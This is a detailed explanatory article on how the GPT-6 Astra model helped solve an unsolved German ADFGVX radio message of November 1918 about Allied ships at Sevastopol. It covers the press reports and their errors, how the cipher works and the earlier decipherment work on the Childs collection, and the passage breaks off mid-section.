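# How GPT-6 Astra solved a German radio message of November 1918

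## What was announced in September 2026

On 17 September 2026, a writer who goes by the name prinz published the solution of an encrypted radio message that a German station sent on 27 November 1918, sixteen days after the armistice that ended the fighting in the First World War. GPT-6 Astra, a model made by the US company OpenAI, had found the solution. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) translates the message as "an English cruiser arrived at Sevastopol on the ?4th", followed by "an Allied squadron follows on the 26th". Sevastopol is a port in Crimea, on the Black Sea. The question mark stands for a character that came out wrong, since the German text has S4STEN where one expects a date such as 24STEN ("24th"). According to the log of the British cruiser HMS Canterbury, the ship reached Sevastopol on 24 November.

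prinz announced the result twice on the same day, in a newsletter on the platform Substack and in a shorter post on X, under the handle @deredleritt3r. Neither post claims very much. On X prinz wrote that the message "to my knowledge, has never been deciphered before". The newsletter has the same reservation in two places and ends by calling the whole thing a "minor (but I think really cool) result". It is the fuller of the two posts, with a picture of the encrypted message as printed, the German text, the key, the first steps of the working and two pages from the ship's log.

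Not much about prinz is public. Reletter's *prinz*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, has fifteen issues over about a year, under the motto "be not afraid of greatness". The earlier titles it lists are about AI and large law firms, and about the race between AI companies to build systems that improve their own successors. None of them concerns ciphers. A later issue does: there prinz goes back to the same group of German messages with a second one, labelled RICHI-240, and refers to the Sevastopol message as RICHI-170. (Its encrypted text is 170 letters long, which is presumably where the number comes from.)

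GPT-6 Astra is a large language model, a program that OpenAI trained on enormous amounts of text and that answers requests in ordinary language. It can also carry out long tasks by itself, browsing the web and writing software, so the same system could work on a cipher and then look up a ship's log.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, two weeks before prinz's post. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists cybersecurity among the fields where the company considers the model its most advanced. Axios also reported that OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. prinz mentions no special access. OpenAI's Greg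 Brockman closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person at every kind of task. Expectations were therefore high when reporters came across a small historical puzzle in a newsletter.

### Cracked, decoded, solved

Reporters used "cracked", "decoded" and "deciphered" interchangeably to describe what the model did with the message. These words have slightly different meanings, and how impressive the result is depends on which one applies, so a few terms need defining first.

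Two neighbours might leave each other encrypted notes on a garden gate. The *plaintext* is the readable text of a message, before encryption or after decryption, such as MEET AT NOON. The *ciphertext* is the encrypted text that the sender sends and anybody else can pick up. If the neighbours replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, the ciphertext is NFFU BU OPPO. The *key* is the secret word or setting they share, which determines how the cipher works for a given message. Here the key is one, because each letter moves one step along the alphabet, and next week they may agree on four.

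*Decrypting* means turning ciphertext into plaintext with a key one already has. The second neighbour decrypts the note by moving every letter back a step. *Breaking* means recovering the plaintext or the key without being given the key. A passer-by can break the note by copying it, guessing that the two-letter word in the middle might be AT, and working out the rest from there. *Solving* means reaching a correct plaintext by either route, so the neighbour and the passer-by can both solve the note.

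The key to the Sevastopol message, the German word TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("movement of troops"), had been in print for decades. prinz refers the reader to the pages on it in *The History and Principles of German Military Ciphers, 1914–1918* by James Rives Childs, a US officer who collected intercepted German messages during the war. The model had to find that this key fits this message, although by the printed dates it should not. That is more than decrypting a message with a key already known to fit, but much less than breaking the cipher without a key, which is what most headlines suggest. "Solve" is the safe verb, and prinz uses it in the title.

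In the same week, GPT-6 Astra clearly broke a different message. *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) describes a German Army message of 10 July 1941, encrypted on the Enigma machine, that had resisted every attempt since 2005. A user named Carter Leffer directed the model to the unbroken messages on Weierud's website, and it recovered both the key and the plaintext. No known key from that day would have worked. Before the result went public, Leffer sent the details to Weierud, a specialist in this material, who found it "immediately clear" that they were correct. This result is easy to confuse with the one prinz published, because Weierud's page and prinz's post are both dated 17 September, but prinz's result concerns a hand cipher of 1918 with a printed key.

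### The list of fifty

The Sevastopol message reached prinz through *The Top 50 unsolved encrypted messages*, a well-known list by Klaus Schmeh on the German science blogging site Scienceblogs.de. The cryptography history website Cipher Machines and Cryptology describes Schmeh as a well-established expert in historical cryptography whose blog on codes and ciphers goes back to 2013. The list counts down the fifty unsolved cryptograms that Schmeh considers most important, ending with the most famous. The Voynich manuscript, a book in an unknown script, is ranked first, and the Zodiac Killer's letters are second.

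The German radio messages of 1918 share one entry, number 46, on Schmeh's list of fifty cryptograms. Schmeh counted "some 20" of them as unsolved, while prinz writes "over a dozen". WinFuture's *KI knackt Weltkriegs-Funkspruch* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the message's prominence by placing the message itself on the list. The list is also not current. In it, Schmeh describes a puzzle from 1999 as unbroken "18 years later", which dates the wording to about 2017.

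Number 46 also differs from the Voynich manuscript in that its cipher is fully known. Nobody knows how the manuscript's text works, or whether it is a text at all. The radio message was encrypted with ADFGVX, which replaces every letter or digit with a pair of letters and then shuffles the result. In the article on number 46 in *The Top 50 unsolved encrypted messages*, Schmeh (2017) explains that the German Army and diplomatic services used this cipher in the last months of the war for radio traffic between Germany and its outposts in the Balkans, the Black Sea and the Middle East. Childs preserved hundreds of these messages, dated July to December 1918. George Lasry, an expert in breaking historical ciphers, and three colleagues later solved nearly all of them, but the Sevastopol message was among those left unsolved.

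### What the press made of it

The computer press picked up the story two days after prinz's post. On 19 September, Tyson (2026) covered it for the US site Tom's Hardware in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 108-year-old unsolved WWI German code*. The headline gets the model's name wrong. It is called GPT-6 Astra, while ChatGPT is OpenAI's chat application. The headline also rounds up the message's age, harmlessly, from 107 years and almost ten months (27 November 1918 to 17 September 2026). A more serious problem is that the headline continues with "for the first time" but omits prinz's qualification, "to my knowledge". That same evening, Dexter (2026) reported on the Russian site iXBT, in *106 лет никто не мог прочитать немецкий шифр времени Первой мировой войны*, that nobody had been able to read the message for 106 years, which is a subtraction error.

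The rest of Tyson's headline calls the message "enemy movement intelligence" and a "fleet warning", as if the war were still going on. *Столетняя загадка* (Семеренко, 2026), published on 25 September in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, points out that the message dates from 27 November, after the armistice of 11 November, so it recorded what was happening and could not have changed the course of the war. The point is sensible, though Семеренко credits it to prinz, whose newsletter post doesn't mention the armistice. Other parts of the Focus article are less reliable. Its first sentence calls GPT-6 the product of a company named Astra, though the next paragraph names OpenAI. The article also says the message stayed classified for many years, but anyone with Childs's book could look at the ciphertext.

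Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026), published on 21 September, contains a potentially more damaging error. It gives 29 November as the date the message was sent, while prinz gives 27 November. This is almost certainly a slip, since Tech Times UK works from the same newsletter post and mentions no other source for the date. The two-day difference matters because the puzzle is a gap between dates. The printed record has the key in use from 9 December, which is twelve days after the message was sent, not ten.

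Tech Times UK also reports that the message went to the German High Command and was "apparently intended for a naval command officer or admiral". It gives no source, and neither the solved text nor prinz's commentary names a sender or recipient. WinFuture, Focus and the other detailed reports don't make this claim. It may come from a heading on the printed page that prinz reproduces as a picture, but Tech Times UK does not point to one. A report from the Black Sea to a headquarters in Germany would fit the traffic that Schmeh describes, but so would many other messages. The claimed recipient is best left out until someone produces a document that supports it.

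On 30 September the Spanish newspaper Qué! reported, in its summary of *GPT-6 Astra descifra un mensaje cifrado de la Primera Guerra Mundial* (2026), that OpenAI had apparently deciphered the message with its model. OpenAI built the model, but a user, prinz, applied it to these messages and published the results. Several outlets, including Tech Times UK and WinFuture, call prinz a developer. prinz's post does not mention an occupation, and the earlier newsletters, which cover law firms, give no particular reason to assume this one.

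WinFuture gave the correct date and age ("just under 108 years") and pointed out that the route to the solution was more mundane than it looked. According to its headline, however, historians were wrong for 108 years. This claim goes back to a guess by the model, which prinz reports as a hypothesis, that earlier attempts may have failed because people believed the key came into use only on 9 December. Even if the guess is right, it cannot apply to 108 years of effort, because Schmeh's impression was that hardly anyone took an interest in these leftover messages before Lasry came across them. Родина's *Немецкую шифровку 1918-го про Севастополь взломал ИИ и нашел странную нестыковку* (2026), published in a Russian history magazine on 7 October, makes the opposite mistake and describes the message as untouched for the whole period, but Childs had printed it, Schmeh had put the group on a public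 list, and Lasry's team had worked through the collection.

Two of the less prominent reports were the most careful. On 20 September, Antipov (2026) wrote in *Секрет Севастополя раскрыт спустя целый век*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the claim of a first solution rests on what prinz knows and that prinz had offered no independent check of the cryptographic work. Antipov added that nobody had established whether earlier researchers ruled the key out because of its date. A day later, PCWPlus' *Első világháborús német rádióüzenetet fejtett meg az ChatGPT* reported in Hungarian that experts had not confirmed the solution, but that its match with the naval records made it fairly likely to be right.

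## How the ADFGVX cipher works

ADFGVX is a hand cipher, so a clerk with the key needed only pencil and paper to encrypt or decrypt a message. It is named after the only letters that appear in its ciphertext, which are A, D, F, G, V and X. In this section, *symbol* means one of these six ciphertext letters, and *letter* means a letter of the plaintext. Encryption has two steps, replacing the plaintext with pairs of symbols and then shuffling the symbols, and each step has its own part of the key.

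Schmeh's article on the unsolved messages illustrates both steps by encrypting I HAVE A DREAM with a key consisting of the words HOUSE and ROBIN.

### The substitution square

The first step needs a *substitution square*, a table of six rows and six columns with one symbol at the head of each. Its 36 cells have room for the 26 letters of the alphabet and the ten digits. The clerk writes HOUSE into the first cells, then the rest of the alphabet in its usual order, then the digits:

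| | A | D | F | G | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | H | O | U | S | E | A |
| **Row D** | B | C | D | F | G | I |
| **Row F** | J | K | L | M | N | P |
| **Row G** | Q | R | T | V | W | X |
| **Row V** | Y | Z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Row X** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

To encrypt a letter, the clerk finds it in the square and writes down the symbol of its row, followed by the symbol of its column. The letter I stands in row D and column X, so it becomes DX. The whole sentence, without its spaces, comes out like this:

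| Plaintext | I | H | A | V | E | A | D | R | E | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | DX | AA | AX | GG | AV | AX | DF | GD | AV | AX | FG |

Eleven letters have become 22 symbols. The substitution always doubles the length, so a complete ADFGVX message has an even number of symbols.

The square can also be filled without a key word. According to *ADFGVX Cipher*, a set of university course notes (Christensen, 2019), the letters and digits were typically in random order, so the sender and receiver both needed a written copy of the square.

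Operators sent the messages by radio in Morse code, and the usual explanation for the choice of these six letters is that their Morse signals are hard to confuse. Christensen adds that it is quicker to train an operator who has to know only six signals. Static could still turn D (dash-dot-dot) into X (dash-dot-dot-dash) or the reverse, because the two signals differ only by the final dash.

### The columns

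The second step is a *columnar transposition*. The clerk writes the 22 symbols in rows under the second key word, ROBIN, with one symbol below each letter. The numbers in the first row of the table give the alphabetical order of the key letters, from B to R:

| R | O | B | I | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | X | A | A | A |
| X | G | G | A | V |
| A | X | D | F | G |
| D | A | V | A | X |
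| F | G | | | |

Then the clerk takes the columns in that order:

| B | I | N | O | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | X | D |
| G | A | V | G | X |
| D | F | G | X | A |
| V | A | X | A | D |
| | | | G | F |

Reading down each column in turn produces the ciphertext:

AGDV AAFA AVGX XGXAG DXADF

The gaps here mark the ends of the columns, which a sender would want to hide. Operators typically sent the symbols in blocks of five, so the message would go out as AGDVA AFAAV GXXGX AGDXA DF.

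The last row of the first table is short, and the receiver has to allow for that. Konheim, in *Cryptanalysis of ADFGVX Encipherment Systems*, puts the rule in general form. A plaintext of *n* characters becomes 2*n* symbols, and under a key of *N* columns

2*n* = *rN* + *s*, where *s* is smaller than *N*.

There are *r* full rows and, unless *s* is zero, a last row with *s* symbols. The leftmost *s* columns are therefore one symbol longer than the others. In the example, 22 = 4 × 5 + 2, so the columns under R and O have five symbols and the other three have four.

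*A Methodology for the Cryptanalysis of Classical Ciphers with Search Metaheuristics* (Lasry, 2018) describes decryption as the same steps in reverse. A receiver with the key draws an empty table under ROBIN, works out from the message's length alone which cells in the last row will stay empty, and marks them. The receiver then writes the first four symbols of the ciphertext under B, the next four under I, the next four under N, the next five under O and the last five under R. Reading the table row by row gives the original pairs, which the receiver uses the square to turn back into letters.

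Many key words repeat a letter. CrypTool's *ADFG(V)X*, a page on an educational website about ciphers, uses the example MYKEY, in which the first Y counts as column four and the second as column five. In the square, a repeated letter is written only the first time it appears. HOUSE and ROBIN have no repeated letters, but the key to the Sevastopol message has several.

prinz also explains the cipher with the HOUSE square, and encrypts the word PRINZ as FX GD DX FV VD. That is only the first step. The transposition comes later in the post, when prinz writes the real key, TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, across 19 columns. Anyone who stops reading after the first example will think ADFGVX a much weaker cipher than it was. With ROBIN as the second step, PRINZ would become GVDVD DXFFX.

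German operators in 1918 used much longer keys than ROBIN. The keys Lasry analysed had between 16 and 23 columns, and the messages averaged 215 symbols, so a typical table was only about ten rows deep.

### Why the two steps together are hard to break

With the square alone, I HAVE A DREAM would become DX AA AX GG AV AX DF GD AV AX FG. Every A becomes AX and every E becomes AV, so the most common pair in a long German message would very probably stand for E. A codebreaker could then work out the other letters as in a newspaper puzzle. CrypTool considers the square alone no more secure than a Caesar cipher, the simple shift in the two neighbours' notes. The square can be filled in roughly 4 × 10⁴¹ ways, while a Caesar cipher has only 25 useful keys, but this makes little difference in practice because a codebreaker who counts pairs does not have to try out squares.

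The transposition alone is not much better. Under ROBIN, the sentence would become ARVEEAHDIAM. The letters are unchanged, so the codebreaker only has to put them back in order. In German, the combination CH is a great help with this. Around the end of 1918, Childs gave this as the reason a simple columnar transposition offers very little security in German, in his report *German Military Ciphers from February to November 1918*. He added that the Germans hardly ever used one.

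The combination is harder to break because the transposition separates the two symbols that stand for each letter. In the example, the first step turns the opening I into DX. The D then goes to the top of the R column and the X to the top of the O column, so the D becomes the 18th symbol of the ciphertext and the X the 13th. The two Gs that stand for the V of HAVE become the 2nd and 14th symbols. Cryptographers call this splitting *fractionation*.

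A codebreaker who cuts the ciphertext into pairs gets AG DV AA FA AV GX XG XA GD XA DF. The pair AX, which stood for A three times, no longer appears, and XA occurs twice only by accident. Counting pairs is therefore useless until the codebreaker undoes the transposition. The trick with CH no longer helps with that, because the ciphertext contains only scattered halves of the pairs that stood for C and H. According to Lasry, the designers knew that codebreakers could solve either kind of cipher separately, and expected fractionation to make the combination much more secure.

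The cipher also has about 10⁶⁴ possible keys, a figure Lasry gets by multiplying the number of ways to fill the square by the number of possible column orders for 16 to 23 columns. That is too many to try one by one, but a large number of keys is little evidence that a cipher can resist cleverer methods. The square used alone, for example, is easy to break even though it too has an enormous number of keys.

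### Wrong, missing and extra symbols

The cipher is vulnerable in practice to *garbles*, which are wrong, missing or extra symbols caused by errors in encrypting, sending, intercepting or copying a message. This matters a good deal for old intercepts. How much harm a garble does depends on whether the symbol is wrong, missing or extra.

Suppose the receiver of I HAVE A DREAM hears the second symbol as F instead of G. Every other symbol stays in its place, so only the pair containing this symbol changes, from GG to GF. In the HOUSE square GF is T, so the receiver reads I HATE A DREAM, with one wrong letter out of eleven.

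Suppose the receiver misses the second symbol and doesn't notice. Only 21 symbols remain, and every symbol after the gap moves up by one. The receiver also gets the column lengths wrong, because 21 symbols leave only one in the last row. Decrypted with the correct key, the message now reads FH35MHY5QA, with one symbol left over. Only the H near the beginning and the A near the end are still right, by chance. An extra symbol causes similar errors by moving every later symbol back by one.

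A gap at the end of the ciphertext does less damage. If only the last symbol is missing, the same receiver gets XHOVE9DQEA, with six of the eleven letters correct and in place, because the columns at the start of the ciphertext have kept their symbols and only the one under R has shifted. A symbol missing near the start, however, can make a correct key look wrong.

The odd number of symbols would alert a careful receiver. German operators also put a symbol count in the heading. Childs prints a sample message headed CHI-82 that has 82 symbols, so the 170 in RICHI-170 is a symbol count too. A count can show that a symbol is missing, but the receiver still has to find the column with the gap. In *Military Cryptanalysis, Part IV*, a US Army textbook, Friedman (1941) also warns codebreakers that omitting or adding one letter when they copy a transposition usually forces them to rewrite their work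 sheets and start again.

Clerks could introduce errors before a message was sent. Childs describes another German cipher, used between Berlin and the East, that required clerks to transpose each message twice. Clerks at the smaller stations around the Black Sea sometimes did it only once, which made the message far easier to break. In his experience, the mistake always came from an outlying station, such as Poti, Nicolaiev, Constantinople or Sevastopol, and never from Berlin. This is a reason not to assume that every surviving ADFGVX ciphertext was enciphered correctly, although it does not show that clerks were equally careless with that cipher.

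### From the Western Front to the Black Sea

Fritz Nebel, a German radio staff officer, designed the cipher. His first version, ADFGX, had five symbols and a square of 25 cells, with no J and no digits. The German army began to use it on the Western Front in March 1918, weeks before its major offensive of 21 March. Childs gives the starting date as 1 March, while Konheim, Christensen and CrypTool give 5 March. Division and corps headquarters used the cipher among themselves and changed the key every day.

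Georges Painvin, an artillery captain, worked on the cipher for the French. At first he had too few messages, and his superior, François Cartier, doubted he would succeed, according to a passage from David Kahn's *The Codebreakers* that Christensen quotes. The offensive greatly increased radio traffic, and on 6 April Painvin recovered his first key, the one for 1 April. By the end of May he needed only a day or two to recover a key. On 1 June a sixth symbol, V, appeared in the messages. The Germans had enlarged the square to 36 cells, which made room for J and the digits. According to CrypTool, Painvin broke a message in the new version the next day.

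CrypTool says that a message Painvin solved soon afterwards was arguably one of the most important reasons why the German attack failed. Childs, who worked on the same ciphers and wrote within months of the events, says only that the French once found a key so quickly that they could completely frustrate an important German movement. He also reports that the Allies recovered only ten daily keys on the Western Front in the whole war. Those were busy days, so the ten keys opened about half of all the messages the Allies received. Painvin had to solve each new key from scratch, and his methods required luck, such as two messages that began or ended in the same way.

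In July 1918 Berlin began to use ADFGVX for its radio traffic with the East, which includes the Sevastopol message. According to Childs, this traffic covered the German-occupied parts of Russia, Constantinople, and the Black Sea ports of Sevastopol, Nicolaiev (now Mykolaiv, Ukraine) and Poti (Georgia). Eastern messages carried the prefix RICHI, and western ones CHI. The cipher was the same, but each key stayed in force longer in the East, for two days at first and for three from 1 September. This span is the *key period*.

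British and US listeners intercepted this traffic. The first messages that Childs's section solved, in August, contained little of value, but later ones became more interesting as Germany's allies collapsed. On 2 November the section found the key for that day and the next in an hour and a half, and used it to read a thirteen-part message about how General Mackensen, the German commander in Romania, proposed to retreat. The traffic continued after the armistice, and the solved messages kept gaining in importance for a few weeks. However, Lasry, Niebel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deciphering ADFGVX messages from the Eastern Front of World War I* that significant parts of the intercepted material were of low quality.

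A general method for breaking ADFGVX, which doesn't require messages with matching beginnings or endings, has existed for about a century. Lasry credits Childs with the first, shortly after the armistice, and says that Marcel Givierge, the head of the French cipher bureau, independently developed a very similar one in the early 1920s. *General Solution for the ADFGVX Cipher System*, a confidential US War Department paper of 1934, contains another version by three of the department's codebreakers, who finished their work before they came across Givierge's. Friedman's 1941 textbook has a long chapter on the subject. However, the War Department's demonstration uses twelve messages in the same key, and a codebreaker with a single message of 170 symbols has far less text to work with.

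## What "unsolved" meant for this message

An encrypted message can remain unsolved for at least three reasons. Nobody may know how the cipher works, as with the Voynich manuscript. The cipher may be familiar but the key missing, as with the Enigma message of July 1941. Or the right key may already be in print but nobody has matched it to the message, as happened with the Sevastopol message. The people who worked on the leftover messages before 2026 thought instead that they probably had the right keys and that the texts were damaged, and they were right in most of the cases they managed to settle.

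### The Childs collection

Five US listening posts alone picked up 72,688 German messages between the autumn of 1917 and the end of the war. Lasry, who takes this figure from David Kahn, adds that most of the intercepted material is gone. The British Army destroyed nearly all its intelligence files, and only 25 of the 3,330 files on its codebreakers in France survive. The German navy destroyed almost all its documents from the period, and most of the German army's records disappeared during and after the Second World War. So a German copy of the Sevastopol message with the plaintext is unlikely to turn up.

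The eastern ADFGVX traffic survives because Childs, who served in G.2 A.6, the codebreaking section of the American Expeditionary Forces, kept the logs. The Allies began intercepting this traffic in July 1918, but his logs cover only September to December. They appeared in print in 2000, thirteen years after his death, as an appendix to his *General Solution of the ADFGVX Cipher System*. (The War Department's paper of 1934 has almost the same title.) Lasry counts 460 radio messages in the book. Some went out in several parts, each with its own ciphertext, so there are 668 ciphertexts in all, and people usually count these as "messages". They appear in the order they were intercepted, so a request for 4,000 pairs of boots can come next to a report of troops on the march. The Sevastopol message is on page 217, according to prinz.

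How much of this traffic the Allies could read in 1918 depends on whether one counts days or messages. In his report of about December 1918, Childs counts 17 solved keys from July to the end of November, which together covered 44 days, or roughly a third of the period. Lasry and colleagues, however, write that the British and Americans recovered most of the keys and read most of the messages. The share of messages could well be higher than the share of days if little was sent on the days without a key. The surviving traffic is uneven, since more than half of the messages that Lasry's team later read come from the first twelve days of November.

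The Allied codebreakers depended on luck, as Painvin had. According to the War Department, at the close of the war they could recover an ADFGVX key only if they had messages with similar beginnings or endings, or several messages that exactly filled the last row of their tables. If a key period produced no such messages, its traffic stayed unread.

Some of the messages the Allies did read were about ciphers. A German general, Kress von Kressenstein, had been using a very simple cipher of his own for important messages, and the Allies solved it. A few days later, they also read an ADFGVX message from the chief signal officer in Berlin. According to Childs, it banned the general's cipher because Berlin, too, had solved it "at once".

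If the printed dates are right, TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG is not one of the 17 keys. Childs's total stops at the end of November, and he dates this key from 9 December in his other book, the *History and Principles*. Anyone matching the message to its key therefore needed both books.

### 618 messages out of 668

Lasry wrote the 2017 paper with the historian Ingo Niebel, Nils Kopal, and Arno Wacker, who supervised Lasry's doctoral thesis at the University of Kassel. The paper appeared in the March issue of the journal *Cryptologia*. The team developed a computerised method that recovers ADFGVX keys from ciphertext alone, and used it to read 618 of the 668 messages (93 per cent).

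Much of the work came after the decryption. The team had to reassemble longer messages, correct garbles until the German was readable, and identify the stations and people behind the call signs and abbreviations. According to Lasry, they often had to revise their interpretation of a call sign as they analysed more messages. Historians of the war could help only a little, because most of them concentrate on the Western Front and stop at the armistice of 11 November, while much of this traffic is later. The messages come from an area stretching from the Baltic to northern Iraq. Among other things, they cover the German withdrawal from Romania and how communications were affected by the Kiel mutiny, the sailors' revolt that set off the German revolution of November 1918. Lasry and colleagues planned to publish all the decrypted messages online.

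This left 50 messages unread. Schmeh, using material from Lasry, published some 20 of them on his blog in February 2017. The other 30 or so may have been too short or too badly damaged to be worth publishing, but that is a guess.

Lasry commented on Schmeh's article on 23 February, the day it appeared. He thought that most of the unsolved messages very probably used keys he had already recovered, and that something had gone wrong when the Germans encrypted or sent them, or when the Allies wrote them down. After a lot of trial and error, he had solved similar messages, where the problem was usually a few missing or extra groups of symbols, but he had had no success with the ones on Schmeh's page. The next day he posted his keys, and Schmeh put them beside the messages and remarked that the list almost certainly contained every key of the period.

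### What readers did with the leftovers

The first solution came on 1 March, when a reader called Armin found that a message on page 100 of Childs's book lacked two symbols. With these restored, it reported no disturbance by the enemy and two enemy divisions marching on Belgrade. Another reader, Norbert, posted four more solutions the same day, and on 3 March Schmeh wondered whether most or even all of the messages were now solved. On 12 March Norbert counted eight solved messages and noted that this was less than half.

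By early May the readers and Lasry had read twelve, two of them only in fragments:

| Page in Childs's book | Subject | What had gone wrong | Who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Two enemy divisions marching on Belgrade | Two symbols missing | Armin |
| 105 | Naval staff telegram for the Mediterranean Division | Three extra symbols | Norbert |
| 109 | Evening report, troops marching on Belgrade | Extra symbols | Norbert |
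| 132 | Request to repeat a telegram | Clerk's slip in the encryption | Thomas, Norbert |
| 146 | Radio station at Kerch in Crimea and its call sign | Missing and extra symbols | Norbert |
| 164, part 3 | Fragments about Temesvár, now Timișoara in Romania | Many illegible symbols | Norbert |
| 164, part 5 | Fragments, otherwise nothing important to report | Wrong, missing and extra symbols | Norbert |
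| 171 | Rouble rising sharply in Ukraine and Poland | Wrong, missing and extra symbols | Norbert |
| 176 | A breakthrough in preparation | Missing symbols | Norbert |
| 187, two parts | Order to monitor Russian and Polish army radio | Key not on Lasry's list | Norbert, Lasry |
| 215 | Allied fleet bringing two divisions, with a mention of Kerch | Missing symbols | Norbert, Max Baertl |

Lasry's diagnosis was correct for ten of the twelve. Most of the errors could have happened at either end of the radio link, but Norbert traced the one on page 132 to the sender. The message had 155 symbols, an odd number, because the German clerk had written three Vs for a letter G instead of the two specified in the square.

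Some of the solutions are more certain than others. The message about the rouble decrypts to almost continuous German, which could hardly happen by chance. The solution to the message on page 215, sent on 22 November, is much rougher. Norbert recovered stretches about Kerch, an Allied fleet, two divisions and New Zealanders, but could not finish it. Eight days later Max Baertl, who tidied up many of the texts, supplied a complete version. The general subject is clear enough, but the exact wording is partly Baertl's. Like the message of 27 November, this one reports Allied forces arriving in the Black Sea, but it used the ordinary key for its date and had gone unsolved only because symbols were missing.

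Berlin sent the two parts on page 187 on the morning of 13 November, the first with the western prefix CHI and the second with the eastern prefix RICHI. Norbert thought it very unlikely that a clerk would use two keys for one message. He suspected that the clerk had encrypted both parts with the key for the CHI traffic and that the radio operator had then changed the second prefix. Lasry ran the two parts through his program together and found a key that was not on his list. The decrypted text ordered full coverage of Russian and Polish army radio traffic. Norbert then noticed that Berlin had sent the same order a few hours earlier in a different key, and that Lasry's team had already read that version.

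So the list did not contain every key. A message could be on Schmeh's page because nobody had yet tried the right key, even if nothing was seriously wrong with its text. The case also gives some idea of how much text Lasry's program needed to find a new key. The two parts had about 350 symbols in total and a key of 16 columns, and Lasry was pleased that the program worked on so little text. The Sevastopol message has half as many symbols and a key of 19 columns, so the program would probably have had trouble finding its key from that message alone.

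These solutions also reduce the number of messages still unsolved. prinz wrote in 2026 that "over a dozen" had eluded all efforts. If Schmeh's page began with about 20 messages and readers solved twelve, two of them only in fragments, about eight should remain, or at most ten if the fragments count as unsolved. The figure seems to come from the page without the solutions in the comments. For the whole Childs collection, it is if anything too low, because 50 minus twelve is 38.

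### Why nobody matched the key

Lasry's list has 14 rows. Each gives the dates of a key, the order of its columns, its substitution square and the number of messages his team read with it. These numbers add up to 618, so the list accounts for every message the team had solved. From 28 October to 1 December there is no day without a key. The last five rows look like this, without the column orders and squares:

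| Dates of the key | Columns | Messages read |
|---|---|---|
| 16–18 November and 7–9 December | 19 | 36 |
| 19–21 November | 20 | 12 |
| 22–24 November | 22 | 26 |
| 25–28 November | 23 | 33 |
| 28 November–1 December | 16 | 29 |

Repairing the text of the Sevastopol message could not have helped as long as people used the key for its printed date, 27 November. That key had already decrypted 33 messages, so when it produced nonsense from this one, the obvious conclusion was that the message had lost or gained symbols somewhere. Lasry had given the same explanation for the unsolved messages in general, and ten of the readers' solutions supported it.

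None of the 14 keys on Lasry's list is TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG. When prinz numbers the word's 19 letters alphabetically, the first two get 16 and 13. The list has two keys with 19 columns, one beginning with 3 and 16 and the other with 7 and 12. Lasry's squares also all look randomly filled, while the square in prinz's post comes from the same German word as the columns. A solver could not have arrived at this key by adjusting one from the list.

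This makes the model's guess about the starting date of 9 December less convincing. The date would explain why somebody who knew the key might not have tried it on a message from November, but there is no sign that the people who worked on these messages in 2017 considered the key at all. Nobody mentions it in the 56-comment discussion on Schmeh's blog. Someone may have known the key and rejected it in private, but the simpler explanation is that people used the list Schmeh had given them, which didn't include it.

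The list stops on 9 December, the day from which Childs dates TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG. Other keys in the list also overlap by a day, since 28 November falls in two rows. The key in Childs's other book could therefore be the next one in the series, and Lasry's team would not have needed it if few or none of the messages they could read came from later in December. The assurance that the list was complete would then have been nearly right for the dates it covered, but misleading for the one message that used a key from outside those dates.

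Other evidence in the same material suggested that the dates were not strictly reliable. The key for 16–18 November was used again three weeks later, on 7–9 December. Two keys share the dates 13–15 November, one with 13 messages and the other with 52, and the order to monitor Russian and Polish radio added a third key for 13 November. Childs's book also gives two dates for a message on page 73, 26 October in the interception log and 8 November in the message itself. Norbert asked about this, and Lasry had no explanation. A key that appears twelve days before its printed date is therefore not the only oddity of this sort in the collection. In 2017 it would have been reasonable to try every known key on every leftover message, whatever the dates, but even that would have failed with Lasry's list alone.

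### Was it the first solution?

Tom's Hardware put "for the first time" in its headline. The German clerk who received the message in 1918 had presumably read it, so the question is whether anybody without the key from the Germans had read it before September 2026.

Lasry's team had not solved the message, at least not by the time Lasry posted the list. All 618 of their solutions used one of the list's 14 keys, and if prinz's solution is right, none of those keys could have produced the text. Lasry still gives the figure of 618 in his 2018 thesis. The readers of Schmeh's blog had not published a solution there either. Their comments discuss messages on about a dozen pages of Childs's book, but not the one on page 217.

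It is harder to rule out a solution by the codebreakers of 1918. Childs had the message in his logs and recorded the key, so somebody in his section could have used the key to read the message that December. prinz, who cites Childs's pages on the key, mentions no solution there. That is some evidence, though not proof, that Childs never matched the key to the message, since a solved message from November would have been a good reason to correct the key's starting date. Allied codebreakers read most of this traffic at the time, as Lasry and colleagues point out, and so few of their papers survive that a solution could easily have been lost.

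An amateur could also have solved the message between 2017 and 2026 and told only a few friends, or posted the text somewhere obscure. prinz does not describe a search for earlier solutions, so the strongest claim the evidence supports is probably "first known solution."

The best places to look for an earlier solution are the online edition of decrypted messages that Lasry's team planned and a table of readers' solutions that Norbert was preparing. Lasry had suggested in May 2017 that somebody collect these solutions in one place. Norbert replied on 17 September 2017, in the last of the 56 comments, that he was working on it. Exactly nine years later, prinz published the solution to the message on page 217.

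## What the published solution consists of

The solution in prinz's post consists of a German key word, the square and the column numbers derived from it, the arithmetic for one letter, and the German text. The ciphertext, the square and the column numbers appear only as pictures, so anyone who wants to continue the arithmetic past the first letter has to type in 170 symbols.

### One word for both steps

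The key is TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, from *Truppen* ("troops") and *Verschiebung* ("shifting" or "movement"). It both fills the square and sets the order of the columns, whereas the I HAVE A DREAM example used HOUSE for the square and ROBIN for the columns.

The square contains each letter of the word only once, in order of first appearance, which gives the 13 letters TRUPENVSCHIBG. The first six fill the top row, labelled A. E is the fifth letter, in column V, so its pair is AV.

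All 19 letters count in the transposition, where prinz numbers them alphabetically:

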